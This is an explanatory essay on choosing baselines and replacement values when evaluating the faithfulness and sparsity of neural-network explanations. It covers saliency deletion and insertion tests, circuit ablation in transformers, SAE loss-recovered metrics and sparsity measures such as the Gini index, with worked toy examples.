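# Choosing baselines when evaluating the faithfulness and sparsity of neural network explanations

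## What a baseline tells you about an explanation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through layers of arithmetic. The settings of that arithmetic, called weights, come from training, and reading them does not reveal why the network labelled a picture "dog". An explanation method tries to identify which inputs, internal units or directions the network's output depends on. Researchers usually judge such a method by a score. For example, they might blank out the pixels that the method ranks highest and record how far the "dog" output falls.

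A 40% drop is hard to interpret on its own, because blanking out the same number of pixels anywhere in the picture might have done as much. A baseline helps researchers check this. It is another way of producing an explanation, which they put through the same test to compare the scores. Many published studies skip this step. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the inner workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count missing baselines among the field's persistent problems. They write that without a comparison against random activations, single neurons or purely behavioural methods, it is unclear whether a method extracts anything meaningful.

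### Kinds of explanation

A saliency map gives every input feature a score and usually appears as a heatmap over an image. A 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a dog gets 50,176 scores, and the highest might cover the dog's head. The simplest method uses gradients, which measure how much the "dog" output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The same idea works on text, where the features are words.

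Feature selection returns a small subset of input features that suffices for the prediction. Suppose a hospital's model estimates cardiac risk from 200 measurements and a selection method returns six of them. This implies that the estimate barely changes when the other 194 carry no information. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) treats such subsets as a sparse form of feature scoring. It describes a common way to get a prediction from a subset, which is to keep the chosen features, reset the rest, and run the model on the result.

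Sparse autoencoders and circuits describe the inside of a network. In recent work that network is usually a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from that list and adds to it. Attention heads move information between tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block handles each token separately. It expands the list into a longer one, passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function, then shrinks the result to the original length and adds it to the residual stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation. Researchers also call the numbers in the residual stream activations.

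Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, which makes them inconvenient units for an explanation. This is the usual argument for training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a wide one-layer network that reconstructs activations from a few active latents. Each latent is a unit of the SAE with its own activation and a direction, a fixed list of numbers that it adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its activation. The SAE turns a list of activations h into latent activations z = σ(Wh + b), where σ typically sets negative values to zero, and returns the reconstruction Dz, where each column of D is one latent's direction. Training pushes Dz towards h while keeping the number of active latents small.

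An SAE trained on a residual stream of 2,000 numbers might have 16,000 latents, 60 of which are active on the word "Paris". Someone who reads the passages that most activate one of those 60 may find that it responds to capital cities.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that supposedly carries out a task. A standard example, which Barez and colleagues retell, comes from a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. After the sequence A B C A B, the model should predict C. One head copies information about each token into the next position, so C's position records that B came before it. A second head, at the final B, finds that information and promotes C as the prediction. The explanation includes only those two heads and the link between them.

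### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Any of these explanations can seem right when it is wrong. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the network computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Researchers had often conflated the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would use it to make a legal decision.

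An explanation that helps users isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because the nicer-looking heatmaps go with the correct answers, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

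A correct explanation can also score badly. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed this with a linear classifier of handwritten digits, for which the true explanation is known because each pixel contributes its value times its weight. They changed the weights on the top-left pixel so that it contributed more than any other pixel to every digit's score. All the scores rose by the same amount, so the classifier's decisions did not change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. They then evaluated the explanations from before and after the change with the Pointing Game, which tests whether the pixel with the largest contribution in the explanation falls inside a box around the object. The result fell from 100% to 0% because the top-left pixel is outside the box, even though the explanation was exactly correct both times.

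Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement and human-supplied labels. Researchers can't observe a network's reasoning and compare it with the explanation, so they use proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these proxies rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. An explanation also approximates the model and so loses information, which means that someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness is a matter of degree. This is a large part of why baselines matter, because other methods' scores provide the scale needed to judge how faithful an explanation is.

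Sparsity is how few parts an explanation uses. The parts may be pixels, units in a circuit, or, for an SAE, latents, counted as the average number active per token (written L0). Subhash and colleagues call it compactness, relate it to the mental effort an explanation requires of its user, and note that it often conflicts with faithfulness. For example, a selection that keeps all 200 hospital measurements reproduces the model's estimate perfectly but explains nothing, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing the explanation's size.

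### Two meanings of one word

Papers on explanations use "baseline" for two things, sometimes within a few pages. One is the rival method described above. The other comes from work on saliency. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) starts from the idea that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A network has no built-in way to represent an absent pixel, so the paper uses a "baseline input", such as an all-black image, or a vector of zeros in place of a word. Its method, integrated gradients, then divides up the difference between the network's output on the real input and its output on the baseline input.

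The same need arises in most tests of faithfulness. A researcher who removes a pixel has to put some other value in its place, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes that choice as encoding what counts as a feature's absence. The need also arises inside the network, in ablation, which means overwriting a unit's activation to see what changes. The two senses of "baseline" are easy to mix, and Barez and colleagues use both. Their recommended protocol lists random directions, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), neurons and supervised probes as baseline methods. A few pages earlier, one of their formulas contains a "baseline loss", the model's error when its activations are replaced with zeros, averages or noise.

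Here, a baseline is another method of producing explanations, scored on the same test for comparison. The replacement value is what goes in place of a removed pixel, word or activation. The two are chosen separately, but the replacement value can change how a method compares with a baseline. In *Back to the Baseline*, whose title uses "baseline" to mean the replacement value, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) ran more than 15 saliency methods through one removal test and found that their ranking depended heavily on the replacement value.

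### A worked example

A model that can be checked by hand shows what goes wrong without a comparison method. Let f = 3a + 2b + c + 0d, with all four inputs equal to 1, so the output is 6. An explanation of this model ranks the four features by importance. To test a ranking, we remove the features in that order by setting them to 0 one at a time, and record the output at the start and after each removal. The score is the average of these five outputs. Lower is better, because the output drops sooner when the most important features are removed first.

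| Order of removal | Five outputs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (best) | 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 2.0 |
| Random, average over all orders | 6, 4.5, 3, 1.5, 0 | 3.0 |
| d, c, b, a (worst) | 6, 6, 5, 3, 0 | 4.0 |

The random row gives the average output left when the removal order is random. Each removal takes away a quarter of the original output on average, so three quarters remains after one removal, half after two, and so on.

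Now suppose that a paper reports a score of 2.9 for a new method, averaged over several runs. Chance gives 3.0, so the method has covered only a tenth of the distance from chance to the best score. A single shuffle of the features beats it nearly half the time, since 11 of the 24 possible orders score 2.8 or lower. Without the chance score, a reader who knows only that the output starts at 6 might be impressed, and one who knows the worst possible score, 4.0, would place the method a little more than halfway from worst to best.

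The scores also depend on the replacement value. If the test had replaced each removed feature with 1 instead of 0, no removal would have changed anything, and every ranking would have scored 6.0.

### Four kinds of comparison method

The 3.0 in the example comes from a random control, a comparison method in which the researcher randomises the information under test and leaves the rest alone. It tests whether the score depends on the claimed information at all. Shuffling the order of the pixels tests whether the ranking carries information, while scrambling the network's weights and explaining the scrambled network tests whether the explanation depends on anything the network has learned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general principle behind both tests, that a check has to be able to refute the explanation and that a method whose output stays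 the same when the weights are random explains nothing about the model. For circuits, Barez and colleagues recommend ablating random components "of matched size", since removing twenty units of any kind will usually do some damage.

A random control sometimes reveals a flaw in the test rather than in the explanation method. Wang and Wang masked pixels in ImageNet photographs and found that, early on, a random order made the network's score fall faster than the order from Grad-CAM, a widely used saliency method that marks connected patches. Masking scattered pixels produces images unlike the network's training images, and part of the fall comes from this difference, so they do not conclude that random heatmaps are better. Without the random control, a researcher would have attributed the whole fall to the explanations.

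A simple method is a stronger baseline than chance because comparing against it shows whether a more complex method was needed. In the four-feature model, the gradient of f gives the weights 3, 2, 1 and 0 directly, and so gives the best order. A method that trains for a week and also scores 2.0 is as faithful as the test can measure, but it was unnecessary for this model. For SAEs, the simple baselines are the individual neurons and the principal components of the same activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopts a similar working rule in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They begin with the simplest techniques, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and design new ones only after those have failed.

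Comparing a new method with an established one that people already use for the same job shows whether the new one is an improvement. The comparison can mislead if the established method has a known defect. The original SAE design, for example, penalises the size of latent activations during training, which makes them too small, an effect called shrinkage. Barez and colleagues note that this design now serves mainly as a baseline, and that improvements over it are partly due to shrinkage. A newer SAE can therefore score better on reconstruction without having found better latents.

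The last kind, an upper reference, is a comparison method with information that the method under test lacks, and it shows how much is left to gain. For the four-feature model, trying all 24 orders gives a best score of 2.0, so a method that scores 2.2 could still improve by a fifth of the range between chance and the best score. Trying every order is impossible with 50,176 pixels. For SAEs, a common substitute is a probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in the activations. If an SAE latent picks out French text with 80% accuracy and a probe reaches 82%, the latent has captured nearly all that a simple classifier can extract. If the probe reaches 99%, the SAE has missed a good deal.

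A probe is a fair upper reference for detecting a concept, but its labels only record which texts are French, not whether the network uses that fact. The top-left pixel exposed the same gap in the Pointing Game. To test faithfulness, the researcher still has to change the activations and watch the output.

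## Measuring faithfulness: what to put in place of a removed part

Nearly every test of faithfulness changes part of a computation and measures the effect on the output. If an explanation has found the parts that matter, removing them should greatly change the output, and keeping only those parts should preserve it. Removing a part means overwriting it with another value, and the choice of value can change which explanation scores best.

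### Deletion and insertion

The removal test on the four-feature model goes by the name deletion, or pixel flipping when the features are pixels. Its mirror image is insertion, which starts from an input made entirely of replacement values and restores the features in order of importance. For an input x with d features and an explanation that ranks them:

Deletion = average of f(x with the top k features replaced), over k = 0, 1, ..., d

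Insertion = average of f(x with all but the top k features replaced), over k = 0, 1, ..., d

Here f is the output under study. For an image classifier, it is usually the probability of a class or its logit, the raw score that the network converts into a probability. A good explanation gets a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Conventions vary slightly. For example, *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) and Picard and colleagues leave the untouched input out of the deletion curve, which doesn't affect the ranking because every explanation starts from the same input.

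Keeping the top k of d features is the same as removing the bottom d − k, so a ranking's insertion score equals the deletion score of the reversed ranking. Both scores depend on the replacement value at every step except the one where the input is intact.

### When the replacement value picks the winner

Take the model f = a + 3b at the input a = 4, b = 1, where the output is 7. The gradient gives a weight of 1 to a and 3 to b, so it ranks b first. Another common method, gradient-times-input, multiplies each weight by the feature's value. It gives 4 to a and 3 to b, so it ranks a first. Suppose that the averages over the dataset are a = 3 and b = 0. The deletion scores are then:

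| Replacement values | Remove a first (gradient-times-input) | Remove b first (gradient) | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for both | 7, 3, 0: score 3.33 | 7, 4, 0: score 3.67 | 3.50 |
| Dataset means | 7, 6, 3: score 5.33 | 7, 4, 3: score 4.67 | 5.00 |

Lower scores are better, so gradient-times-input does best when removed parts are replaced with zeros, and the gradient does best when they are replaced with means. Each method does worse than chance on the other test.

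In a linear model, the best ranking of features depends on the replacement values. Replacing feature i, which has weight wᵢ and value xᵢ, with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), and the best ranking sorts the features by that quantity. It equals the feature's whole contribution to the output if rᵢ is zero, and the contribution beyond its average if rᵢ is the feature's mean. For example, if feature a contributes 4 and averages 3, while b contributes 3 and averages 0, then a ranks first with zeros (4 versus 3) and b ranks first with means (3 versus 1). Both are reasonable definitions of importance, and a researcher chooses between them by choosing the replacement value.

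Picard and colleagues proved that in any linear model with zero as the replacement, methods that rank features by weight times input get the lowest deletion score. These methods include gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, occlusion (which replaces one feature at a time and records the drop) and RISE (which averages the output over many random masks).

Their second proposition is that the plain gradient is optimal when the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. As printed, this is backwards. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature raises the expected output by half that feature's weight. The lowest deletion score therefore comes from starting with the smallest weights, which is the reverse of the gradient's ranking. In the two-feature model, adding noise to a first gives average outputs of 7, 7.5 and 9, for a score of 7.83. Starting with b, as the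 gradient does, gives 8.17.

The experiments in the same paper also differ from the proposition in that they overwrite pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. In a linear model, the best ranking then sorts pixels by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5), which generally matches neither the gradient nor gradient-times-input. These differences don't fix the deletion test, because the best ranking still changes with the replacement.

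### Unnatural images

Real networks show the same instability. Picard and colleagues saw rankings shift in the deletion test, which they ran on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared 11 replacement schemes. Some fill the removed pixels with a constant: zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean or median colour, or the image's own average colour. Others use random noise, shuffle pixels across the image or within a small area, or scramble the image's frequency components. The shifts were large enough that a researcher could favour a method by choosing the scheme. Deletion was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, a more recent type of image model.

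Insertion rankings were much more stable on ResNet50, across 14,000 explanations, but partly because they share a bias. Insertion begins with an image that consists only of replacement values and is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Picard and colleagues measured how unnatural each image was to the network by comparing the network's internal activations for that image with those for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from strongly out-of-distribution images, whereas about 80% of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly natural. Insertion therefore favours methods that make the image recognisable again in as few steps as possible, even if they have not found what the network relied on in the original photograph.

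The problem also affects deletion. In Wang and Wang's experiment, the random order beat Grad-CAM on deletion by breaking the image up quickly. Picard and colleagues conclude that a good replacement has to remove information while keeping the image close to the training distribution. They measured the information removed by how far the logits fell. None of the 11 schemes met both requirements, and the ones that removed the most information also produced the most unnatural images.

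A network may also respond to a blank image as if it contained an object. When Picard and colleagues gave images made up entirely of replacement values to a version of ResNet50, it still predicted particular classes with high confidence for most of the replacement schemes. A grey square that covers a dog's head may therefore act as evidence for some other object.

One remedy is to retrain the network on images with parts removed, so that it is used to such images. Another is to fill the gap with realistic content. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared five ways of filling removed patches: the dataset's mean colour, pieces of a random training photograph, a colour sampled from the same image, a classical algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels, and a diffusion model that generates plausible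 content. They removed patches at random and tracked the network's confidence in the original class. Confidence stayed highest with the diffusion model, which they take as evidence that its images are reliable test inputs.

Picard and colleagues read this kind of result differently. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow in the background. A correct explanation highlights the snow, so the deletion test removes the snow first. But the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter landscape, so the diffusion model paints snow back in. The classifier's output barely changes, and the correct explanation gets a bad score. High confidence after removal can mean either that the image still looks natural or that the information is still there, and confidence alone is not enough to tell which.

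They propose making a separate replacement image for each network. They optimise an image until the activations in the last layer before the output are as close to zero as possible, so that the output depends almost entirely on that layer's constant terms. They hold the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average to keep the image fairly natural. The images look very different for the nine networks they tried, which suggests that no single colour or texture works as an empty input for all of them. The method removed information more efficiently than the existing schemes while staying closer to the training data. It is still a compromise, and the optimiser is not guaranteed to find the best image.

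### Can a better score cancel the effect?

Blücher and colleagues tried to fix the score rather than the replacement. They built 40 versions of the removal test from the five fillings, four patch sizes and two differently trained copies of ResNet50, and used each version to compare six saliency methods and a random ordering of the patches on 100 ImageNet photographs. Removing the most influential patches first (deletion) produced 17 different rankings of the methods, and removing the least influential first, which is equivalent to insertion, produced 23. Of the design choices, patch size and filling tied as the best predictors of how closely a ranking matched the most common one on deletion, and patch size alone was the best predictor on insertion. In the versions where the model's confidence fell fastest, the random ordering beat established methods.

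They traced much of the disagreement to the chance score. Let R be the average score of a random ranking, with outputs measured as probabilities. A gentle filling leaves the network confident, so R is high. This leaves plenty of room for a good explanation to beat chance on deletion, where the largest possible gain is R, but little room on insertion, where it is 1 − R. A harsh filling does the reverse. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) adds the two gains:

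SRG = (R − deletion) + (insertion − R) = insertion − deletion

The chance score cancels, so a random ranking scores 0 on average, whatever replaces the removed part. With SRG, the 40 versions ranked the explanation methods in only seven different ways, which differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The scores also varied less across versions. For layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs, the variance fell from 0.0110 on deletion and 0.0128 on insertion to 0.0005 with SRG.

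The result did not hold up in a broader test. Picard and colleagues computed SRG for 12 saliency methods and 10 replacement schemes, again on 14,000 explanations, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's lack of replacements that remove a lot of information. This explanation is probably incomplete, since Blücher and colleagues did include pieces of other photographs, which made confidence drop steeply. The two groups also tested different saliency methods.

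The two-feature model shows why SRG can't work in general. When zeros replace the removed features, removing feature a first has a deletion score of 3.33 and an insertion score of 3.67, so its SRG is +0.33. When means replace them, the scores are 5.33 and 4.67, and its SRG is −0.67. SRG cancels the shift in the chance score from 3.50 to 5.00, but the order that scores better still changes. It adjusts for the average damage a replacement does, but not for a replacement that affects some features more than others.

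Some explanation methods use a replacement value themselves, which gives them an advantage when the test uses the same one. Shapley values, for example, average the effect of adding a feature to many random subsets of the others, and the absent features need some value. In a test by Blücher and colleagues that filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed with the same filling had an SRG of 0.47, and those computed with the mean colour had 0.40. Every other kind of method in the comparison scored below 0.40, so Shapley values would have ranked first without the advantage, but a difference of 0.07 would be enough to change the order of methods with closer scores.

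### Removing words

With text, a researcher can delete a word and close the gap. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, do this in two widely used scores. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the full text x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects:

Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

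A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because removing the selected words weakens the prediction, and low sufficiency, because keeping only those words barely weakens it. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues average each measure over several selections, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

They also report both scores for random selections, which serve as a baseline for the others. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against source texts, explanations from the model's attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and a sufficiency of 0.122. Random words scored almost the same, with 0.034 and 0.122. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text, had a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014.

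Deleting words avoids the need to pick a replacement value, but the resulting text can be as unnatural as a photograph full of grey squares. For example, the top 1% of the words in a film review do not form a review. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) exploited this with a wrapper around the model that detects whether the input is a full or reduced text and adjusts the output accordingly. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 by changing only the model's behaviour on reduced texts, which occur only in the faithfulness test. The model's F1 score, a measure of classification performance, stayed at 58.2.

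### Ablating units inside a network

To remove a part inside a network, the researcher overwrites activations instead of pixels or words. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviews the usual options. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs. Resample ablation, also called activation patching, copies it from a run on another input. Some researchers instead copy it from a run on the same input with random noise added.

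Zeroing, averaging and resampling remove different information. Consider the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which the language model GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Zeroing an attention head removes its entire output, including any signal that a name comes next. Averaging the head's output over sentences with the same structure but different names preserves that signal, because it is constant across the sentences, and removes only the information about which name comes next. Resampling the output from one such sentence also preserves what the two sentences share, but it adds information about the other sentence's names. Zeros and noise are also more likely than averages or resampled values to push the network's activations far from their normal range.

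In earlier work, researchers had identified a circuit for this task and scored it by how much of the model's preference for the right name survived when they ablated everything else:

Share recovered = (logit of "Mary" − logit of "John", circuit only) / (the same difference, full model)

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested a circuit in GPT-2 small with mean ablation, replacing the output of each attention head outside the circuit with its average, and reported that the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's performance. Miller and colleagues varied this procedure. The score rose when they ablated the connections outside the circuit instead of the heads, and fell when they used activations from other inputs instead of averages. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others gave scores below 0%. The original claim was about specific connections at specific token positions, and the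 version of the test that best matched it gave a median score well over 100%.

Computing a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first and then dividing. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match the model on average and still fail on many inputs.

In another of their cases, the score with everything removed depended on what replaced it. The model had to name an athlete's sport from three options. It was right about 33% of the time, which is chance, when the whole model was mean-ablated. Accuracy fell to 0% when the activations were resampled from a sentence about an athlete in a different sport, because they carried the wrong answer.

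The choice of ablation can even change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the algorithms are known exactly. One of these transformers computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's, and one of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. That connection is part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. Three automatic circuit-finding methods, all of which rely on resampling or an approximation to it, had fallen short when previous researchers graded them against the zero-ablation circuit. Miller and colleagues graded them against the resampling circuit, after adapting two of them to work on connections, and all three recovered it perfectly.

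They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Researchers should use zeros to study how GPT-2 comes to output a name at all, and means to study how it gets the right name.

None of these options is strictest in every case. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation on the names task, but in early experiments for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), good scores were much easier to get with resampling, and the resulting circuits were unsatisfying and less complete than those from mean ablation. That paper settled on mean ablation. It also acknowledges that its circuits fail a more demanding test called causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from any input that the explanation treats as equivalent. For example, if a researcher claims that a unit only detects even numbers, its activation on 8 should work as a replacement for its activation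 on 4.

### Scores that depend on a floor

Recent work on circuits usually rescales the result so that 0 means everything is ablated and 1 means the model is intact. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this form, with mean ablation, to compare circuits of neurons with circuits of SAE latents. Their task is subject-verb agreement, and m is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over sentences:

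Faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

Completeness = (m(circuit ablated) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency for text, and completeness corresponds to comprehensiveness, except that lower completeness is better.

The replacement value now affects the faithfulness score through both the ablated units and the floor. Suppose that m is 4 for the full model and 3 for the circuit alone. If ablating everything leaves no preference between the verb forms, the floor is 0 and the faithfulness is 3/4, or 75%. If the researcher instead resamples everything from sentences that need the other verb form, the floor is −4, and the same circuit output gives 7/8, or 88%. In practice, the circuit's output would also change, and it could rise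 or fall.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) follows the same protocol for units and adds a test for connections, which removes a connection by setting a coefficient to zero in a linear approximation of the network. This test measures faithfulness to the approximation, so it is informative about the network only as far as the approximation is accurate.

For SAEs, the simplest score is explained variance, which compares the activations a with their reconstructions â. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) gives the standard formula:

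Explained variance = 1 − (sum of ‖a − â‖²) / (sum of ‖a − mean of a‖²)

The fraction of variance explained by an SAE also depends on a baseline, even though nothing is ablated. An SAE that always outputs the mean activation scores 0. Suppose that an SAE's squared errors add up to 10 and the activations' squared distances from their mean add up to 100, for a score of 90%. If the mean is far from zero, the squared distances from zero might add up to 500, and using zero as the baseline would give the same SAE a score of 98%.

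Explained variance also treats all errors of the same size alike, even though later layers may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others. Researchers therefore put the reconstruction back into the network and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is how badly the model predicts the next token. The usual summary is:

Loss recovered = (loss with zero ablation − loss with SAE) / (loss with zero ablation − original loss)

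*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* calls this one of the most misleading ways to report SAE quality, and a reply in the same thread gives an example. The original loss is 2, the loss with the SAE is 3, and the loss after zeroing the whole residual stream midway through the model is 13. The loss recovered is (13 − 3)/(13 − 2) = 10/11, or 91%. The score is high even though the SAE raises the loss by half, because zeroing the residual stream wipes out everything the model has computed so far and raises the loss much more.

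Bushnaq instead favours asking how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss without an SAE. Loss falls more and more slowly as compute grows, so a small increase in the loss of a good model can correspond to a large drop in compute. For example, suppose that a family of models follows the curve loss = 1.5 + 0.5 × C^(−0.15), where C is training compute as a fraction of what the original model used. The curve is invented, but its shape is typical. Suppose also that mean ablation gives a loss of 7.

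| Loss with SAE (original is 2.0) | Loss recovered, zero floor | Loss recovered, mean floor | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 91% | 80% | 0.07% |
| 2.2 | 98% | 96% | 11% |
| 2.1 | 99% | 98% | 30% |

The middle row is close to a real case. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites OpenAI's finding that putting an SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. Bushnaq knew of no better result and guessed that most SAEs would match models trained with between 1% and 10% of the compute. On the invented curve, an SAE that raises the loss to that of a model trained with just over 10% of the compute still scores 98% on loss recovered.

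Compute equivalence requires a reliable curve for models of the same kind, which is expensive to produce and which outsiders often lack. One person replying to Bushnaq prefers the plain increase in loss for this reason. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* uses another rescaling, 2 minus the ratio of the new loss to the original, which gives the SAE in the first row 50%. If a paper reports the original loss, the loss with the SAE and the loss under a named ablation, readers can compute whichever version they trust.

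### Choosing replacement values

The first step is to decide what should count as a part being absent. Sometimes the research question determines this, as with the two questions about names in GPT-2. For images it rarely does, so it is sensible to use several replacement values with different weaknesses. For example, a realistic fill may leave information behind, while a constant colour may make the image unnatural. If a method being tested uses its own replacement value, at least one of the test's values should differ from it. The random control should be rerun with each value because the chance score also changes.

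The results for zeros and means belong in separate columns. In the two-feature model, averaging the two scores gives 4.33 for removing a first and 4.17 for removing b first. The gradient appears better overall, but only because the gap between the methods happens to be larger with means, and the average hides the fact that their ranking reverses with zeros.

Researchers should also choose the list of replacement values before they see any results. Blücher and colleagues point out that an adversary could promote almost any method by picking a suitable version of the test. An honest researcher who tries six replacement values and reports the one with the clearest result does much the same thing by accident. If a method wins with every value on the list, researchers can claim an advantage across those values, but if it wins with only some, they have to say which.

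## Measuring sparsity and comparing methods at equal sparsity

An explanation that keeps more parts usually gets a better faithfulness score, so comparisons between methods have to account for size. Size is hard to measure because some sparsity scores improve after changes that don't affect the explanation's content, and the same count can mean different things for different methods.

### What each measure rewards

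The simplest measure is L0, the number of non-zero entries. It works well for explanations in which most entries are exactly zero, such as those from an SAE, but badly for saliency maps, because almost all of the 50,176 values in a gradient heatmap differ slightly from zero. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider L0 unsuitable for noisy data because it treats a tiny value the same as a large one. Counting only the entries above a threshold avoids this, but then the result depends on the threshold.

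L1 is the sum of the attributions' absolute values. It is convenient as a training penalty because it changes smoothly, but it is a poor score for comparing methods because halving every attribution halves it.

Three other measures depend on how unevenly the total is spread. Let c₁ to c_N be the absolute attributions from smallest to largest, and let p_k be c_k divided by their sum:

Entropy = −Σ p_k ln p_k

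Hoyer = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1), where L2 is the square root of the sum of squares

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ p_k (N − k + ½)/N

Hurley and Rickard checked 15 measures against six criteria, four of which come from the study of wealth inequality. For example, moving wealth from rich to poor should lower the score, and duplicating the population should not change it. Only the Gini index met all six. The Hoyer measure fails the duplication criterion. It is 0.17 for the attributions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0.13 for two copies of them, while the Gini index is 0.25 for both.

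The Gini index is still easy to raise for free. Suppose that a researcher squares the attributions:

| Measure | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 9, 16 | Sparser means |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 4 | lower |
| L1 | 10 | 30 | lower |
| Entropy | 1.28 | 1.08 | lower |
| Hoyer | 0.17 | 0.41 | higher |
| Gini | 0.25 | 0.42 | higher |

Squaring positive attributions does not change their order, so deletion, insertion and every other faithfulness score that uses only the ranking stay the same. The squared attributions therefore look sparser and equally faithful. Raising the attributions to the tenth power would increase the Gini index to 0.72, close to its maximum of 0.75 for four features.

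Adding four features that the model ignores, each with an attribution of zero, also raises the Gini index of the original explanation from 0.25 to 0.63. One of Hurley and Rickard's criteria requires a sparsity measure to increase when zeros are added. This is sensible for signals, but adding a black border to a photograph can raise the Gini index of its heatmap without making the heatmap easier to read.

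A faithfulness test that uses the attribution values would detect that they had been squared. One such test in the survey by Subhash and colleagues requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the replacement values. If the features of a linear model contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to this difference, the attributions should add up to 10, but their squares add up to 30.

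For tests that use only the ranking, the natural measure of size is the number of features kept. The same survey describes effective complexity, the smallest number of top-ranked features that keeps the expected loss below a fixed tolerance. Squaring the attribution scores does not change this number.

### Curves that cross

Even when researchers agree on how to measure an explanation's size, the result of a comparison can depend on which size they pick. For example, the model f = 3a + b + 6cd outputs 10 when all four inputs equal 1. Removed features are set to 0, so c and d contribute only when both are kept.

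Occlusion removes one feature at a time. The output falls by 3 for a, 1 for b, and 6 for c or d, so occlusion ranks them c, d, a, b. A second method starts from all zeros and adds one feature at a time. The output rises by 3 for a, 1 for b, and 0 for c or d, so this method ranks them a, b, c, d. The table shows how much of the output is left when only the top-ranked features are kept.

| Features kept | Occlusion | Adding one at a time | Random features, average |
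|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In an evaluation that keeps only one feature, adding features beats occlusion 30% to 0%. Occlusion wins when two features are kept, and adding features does worse than chance when three are kept. No single ranking of the features could be best at every size here, because the best single feature, a, is not in the best pair, c and d.

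Comparing sizes at a fixed faithfulness has the same problem, because the ranking depends on the level chosen. To keep at least 30% of the output, occlusion needs two features and the other method needs one. To keep at least half, occlusion still needs two, but the other method needs all four. Averaging the output kept over one, two and three features gives 50% for occlusion and 37% for the other method, which hides the fact that the ranking changes with the number of features.

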